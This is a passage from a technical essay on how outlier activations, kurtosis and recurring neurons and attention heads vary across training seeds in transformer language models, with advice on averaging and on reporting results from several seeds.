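The shared dimension is probably still a coincidence, because the dimensions of an ordinary transformer are interchangeable before training. We can swap any two of them, along with the weights that read from and write to them, without changing what the model computes. The initial weights follow the same distribution for every dimension, and Adam applies the same rule to every weight, so swapping two dimensions before training swaps them in the trained model. Each dimension is therefore equally likely to become the outlier.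 Rotations do not carry through training this way, which is why Adam can favour the axes. Dimensions 1415 and 2533 hold the massive activations in the released LLaMA-2-7B, but a second training run would almost certainly put them in others.

This argument does not apply to the other properties that McClendon and colleagues found to vary between seeds. Models had between one and three sink dimensions, and they differed in the layer where those dimensions arise and in the position of the sink token. A script that always measures the first token at a fixed layer could miss the massive activation in some runs. McClendon and colleagues avoid part of this problem by locating the sink separately in each model.

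Within a run, the largest dimensions stay the same from early in training. In one Pythia-410M run, the final top three were already the top three from about step 4,000 of 143,000. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest dimension changed from 221 to 308 to 207, then stayed the same from about step 5,000 of 40,000. Early ranks are less reliable for lower-ranked dimensions. In the Pythia run, ranks at step 8,000 correlated with the final ranks at only 0.5 to 0.7, and the dimension in fourth place later collapsed.

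Runs with entirely different outlier dimensions can make similar predictions. Kishino, Takase and colleagues compared the probabilities that seven Pythia-410M runs assign to the same texts (*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, 2025). The KL divergence between seeds was about 0.1 bits per byte, compared with 0.15 to 1.7 between Pythia models of different sizes. We can therefore use the index of an outlier dimension to find the outlier in one checkpoint, but we can infer hardly anything from it about how the model behaves.

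### PolyPythias and its two outlier runs

The Pythia seeds come from *PolyPythias*, in which van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) retrained five Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, using nine new seeds each. Including the original runs, there are ten runs per size, each with 154 public checkpoints.

Each seed changes both the initial weights and the data order, so these runs cannot show which matters more. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) separated their effects on the loss of a 300-million-parameter model, with five runs per condition. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both changed, 0.0076 when only the initial weights changed and 0.0072 when only the data order changed. Five runs are too few to rank the two sources, but either alone seems to produce nearly all the variation, so fixing one of them does not make a single run representative.

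Training was mostly consistent across the 50 PolyPythias runs. For each model size and task, van der Wal and colleagues standardised the final accuracies across the ten seeds and flagged runs more than two standard deviations from the mean. They flagged only seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, which were also the only runs with spikes in their training loss.

That rule is vulnerable to masking. If two of ten runs fail equally badly and the other eight agree closely, the two failures lie at most two standard deviations below the mean, however badly they fail. A cutoff based on the median and MAD would flag both.

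The same two runs show how a failed run distorts an average. Van der Wal and colleagues fitted a regression relating each run's standardised accuracy to the training phases it went through. The regression gives values between 0.29 and 0.49 for eight of the 410M seeds, but −0.57 for seed 3 and −2.80 for seed 4.

| Runs included | Mean | Median | Standard deviation | Scaled MAD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
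| All ten | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Without seed 4 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Without seeds 3 and 4 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The mean across all ten runs is lower than the values from eight of them, and one seed accounts for most of the difference. The median hardly changes when the other two runs are left out.

Kishino and colleagues excluded seeds 3 and 4 because of the loss spikes. This is reasonable when the aim is to describe a normal run, but readers also need to know that two of the ten runs were abnormal. For research on outliers, the abnormal runs may be the most useful. Hernández-Cano and colleagues saw kurtosis rise well before one run failed, and researchers could compare seeds 3 and 4 with eight normal runs of the same model.

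As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published the kurtosis or max-to-median ratio of activations for each PolyPythias seed. Neither van der Wal and colleagues nor McClendon and colleagues report these values. The checkpoints are public, so calculating the statistics would require running the models on text but no new training.

### Kurtosis in pairs of runs

Older work contains some evidence on how much kurtosis varies. *Quantizable Transformers* (Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort, 2023) reports the mean and standard deviation of two outlier measures over two training runs of each small model. These models include BERT, the 125-million-parameter OPT and a vision transformer (ViT). Gated attention lets a head reduce its own output, while clipped softmax stretches the attention weights and cuts them off at 0, 1 or both.

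| Model and attention | Largest activation | Kurtosis |
|---|---:|---:|
| BERT, standard | 735 ± 55 | 3,076 ± 262 |
| BERT, clipped only at 1 | 741 ± 66 | 1,707 ± 1,249 |
| BERT, clipped at 0 | 21.5 ± 1.5 | 80 ± 6 |
| BERT, gated | 39.2 ± 26.0 | 201 ± 181 |
| OPT, standard | 340 ± 47 | 1,778 ± 444 |
| OPT, gated | 8.7 ± 0.6 | 18.9 ± 0.9 |
| ViT, standard | 359 ± 81 | 1,018 ± 471 |
| ViT, gated | 79.8 ± 0.5 | 19.9 ± 0.3 |

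With only two runs, the mean and standard deviation determine both values. The kurtoses in the second row must have been about 458 and 2,956 if the standard deviation divides by n, or 824 and 2,590 if it divides by n − 1. Kurtosis therefore differed between the two runs by a factor of three to six, although their largest activations differed by no more than about 20%. BERT has 768 dimensions, so a kurtosis in the thousands must have been computed over activations from several tokens, and a difference in how many tokens had extreme values may explain some of the gap.

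Kurtosis is sometimes more stable across seeds than the largest activation. With a slightly different clipping setting, the largest activation varied by a factor of two to three (715 ± 335), while the kurtosis varied much less (2,159 ± 238).

Two runs are enough to establish the largest effects in the table. Gating reduced OPT's kurtosis by a factor of about 94, far more than changing the seed did. But they don't show whether gating or clipping at 0 works better in BERT. Mean kurtosis was 2.5 times as high with gating, yet one of the two gated runs had lower kurtosis than either clipped run. For larger OPT models, with 350 million and 1.3 billion parameters, Bondarenko and colleagues report one kurtosis value per design and no spread.

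### Neurons and attention heads that recur

Even if the index of a dimension is arbitrary, different runs may learn components that do the same job. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for feed-forward neurons that respond to the same text in five GPT-2 runs with different seeds. For each neuron in one run, they found the neuron in each other run whose activations correlated most with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation obtained after randomly mixing the other run's neurons, and called a neuron universal if the average difference exceeded 0.5.

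In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal across training seeds, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues compared the universal neurons with the rest using the skew and kurtosis of each neuron's input across tokens. Skew is the average cubed deviation from the mean, divided by the cubed standard deviation, and it is positive when the long tail is on the high side. Universal neurons had very high skew and kurtosis, while the others usually had skew near 0 and kurtosis near 3, like a Gaussian.

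High kurtosis helps identify universal neurons because many of them respond to something specific and rare. A neuron that is fully on for 1% of tokens and off for the rest has a skew of 9.8 and a kurtosis of 98. Gurnee and colleagues calculated these statistics in one reference run for each architecture and converted them to percentiles within each layer. The percentiles make layers and models comparable, but they don't show how much a neuron's kurtosis changes between seeds.

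They compared all five GPT-2 medium runs on the kurtosis of each neuron's vocabulary scores, much the same measure that Avrahamy and colleagues later used. The pattern over the layers was very similar in every run, even though most individual neurons had no close match in the other runs. Neurons that promote particular words became more common after the middle of the network, and neurons that suppress them became much more common at the end.

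Attention heads recur across training seeds more consistently in some layers than in others. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small transformers in 26 configurations, with 50 runs for each configuration of two, four or eight layers and five for each of 12 layers. They matched each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another run, using the cosine similarity of their attention weights, and averaged the best scores over runs. In one eight-layer model, the average was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. In the deeper models, heads were more consistent with AdamW than with Adam, with almost no change in perplexity.

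Sinks may inflate these scores. Two heads that send most of their attention to the first token have a high cosine similarity, even if they treat the other tokens differently. Because the first token can attend only to itself, every pair of heads also has one identical entry. This entry counts for more in short prompts, which may partly explain why Bali and colleagues found that stability declined as prompts became longer.

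Bali and colleagues also report that the residual stream is more stable than the attention heads, which seems to conflict with McClendon and colleagues' results. But Bali and colleagues measured the residual stream with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the inner products between tokens. Rotating the stream doesn't change these, so CKA doesn't depend on which dimensions hold the large values. Very long vectors, such as those of sink tokens, also dominate inner products. If the comparison included sink tokens, two runs with the same sinks could have a CKA near 1 even if their activations on other tokens had little in common.

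### Averaging before or after summarising

Because the outlier dimensions change between runs, it matters whether we average over runs before or after calculating the summary statistics. Suppose we train a model with 1,024 dimensions three times, and in each run one dimension has size 1,000, a different one each time, while the others have size 1. If we average the size of each dimension over the runs before summarising, we get three outliers of 334, although each run has a single outlier of 1,000.

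| Calculation | Max-to-median ratio | RMS kurtosis |
|---|---:|---:|
| Each run separately | 1,000 | 1,022 |
| Sizes averaged over three runs first | 334 | 339 |
| Sizes averaged over ten runs first | 101 | 100 |

No run has a kurtosis of 339. Averaging over more seeds makes the result worse, because each dimension is equally likely to be the outlier. With enough seeds, every dimension's average would be about 2 and the RMS kurtosis would be 1, as if the architecture never produced outliers. Calculating the statistic within each run avoids this problem, because kurtosis, the max-to-median ratio and quantiles do not depend on how the dimensions are numbered. Principal components also do not correspond between runs, so PC1 should be removed separately in each run.

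Kurtosis can still vary between runs whose outliers are equally large. In a second hypothetical example, the runs have one, two and three outlier dimensions, all of size 1,000. The max-to-median ratio is 1,000 in every run, but the RMS kurtosis is 1,022, 511 and 341, close to the d/k limit for k equal outliers. The range of one to three sink dimensions that McClendon and colleagues observed could therefore produce a threefold difference in kurtosis even if the outliers were all the same size. Dividing d by the kurtosis gives about 1, 2 and 3, the number of outliers in each run.

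### Reporting several seeds

With only a few runs, showing the statistic for every seed is best. With more, the median and range are a good summary. A mean and standard deviation can imply impossible values. For example, two standard deviations below Bondarenko and colleagues' mean kurtosis of 1,707 is −791, but kurtosis cannot be less than 1. A logarithmic scale suits both kurtosis and the max-to-median ratio, because a doubling takes up the same distance at 20 as at 2,000 and the plotted range cannot extend below zero.

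More text cannot replace more seeds. Suppose we average a statistic over T tokens in each of S runs. If σ_s is the standard deviation between runs and σ_t the standard deviation between tokens within a run, the standard error of the overall average is

√( σ_s²/S + σ_t²/(S·T) )

Extra tokens reduce only the second term. If σ_s is 30% of the mean, σ_t is 100%, and we use a million tokens from each of three runs, the standard error is about 17%. Treating all three million tokens as independent replicates of training would give 0.06%, about 300 times too small. McClendon and colleagues found that the top three dimensions were the same for ten unrelated passages, but that a new seed changed all three in Pythia-410M.

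In *Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention* (Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski, 2026), the effect of a change to attention on the loss varied across five seeds several times more than expected from its standard error on the evaluation text. For experiments with one seed, Zhu and colleagues therefore do not interpret differences below about 0.01 nats, and they state that their intervals cover only uncertainty from the choice of evaluation text. Where they have five seeds, they compare each variant with the standard model trained from the same seed and then average the differences.

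It also helps to state what a seed controls. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) recommends at least five seeds when an effect is large or has an unexpected sign. Those seeds select random attention heads to remove as a control, so varying them measures the uncertainty of the analysis within one trained model. Seeds can also control the training of an SAE, and *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) cites a match of only about 30% between the features of large SAEs trained with different seeds.

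Three training seeds can reveal a large effect, but they are too few to detect rare behavior reliably. If one run in 20 behaves abnormally, three seeds will miss it 86% of the time, and it would take 59 seeds to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one abnormal run. If all the runs come from the same distribution, a fourth run has a 50% chance of falling outside the range of the first three. After ten runs, the chance that the next falls outside their range is still 18%.

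### Well-known results from one run

Many of the best-known measurements of outliers come from one training run per model. They include the four massive activations that Sun and colleagues found in LLaMA-2-7B and the peak sizes in Chen and colleagues' survey. Both groups repeated their measurements on different texts, which shows the results are stable for those trained models. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues' growth law covers 188 layers, but from only nine training runs. Armstrong's results on rounding come from one run of Pythia-160M, and the TinyStories comparison trained one model with each optimiser.

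There is not yet enough public data to measure how much such figures vary between seeds in larger models. According to van der Wal and colleagues, another group trained ten models with the Llama-2-7B architecture from different seeds but did not release the checkpoints.

Massive activations appear in transformers from many developers, so the general finding does not depend on any one of these runs. Small differences between individual models are less certain. In Chen and colleagues' survey, the ratio of the largest activation to the median was about 2.7 times as high in Qwen3.5-27B as in Qwen3.5-9B. Bondarenko and colleagues saw the largest activation vary by a factor of two to three between two runs of the same small model, so the gap between the Qwen models could come from the seeds alone. The 80-fold range across the whole survey is much harder to explain by differences in seed.
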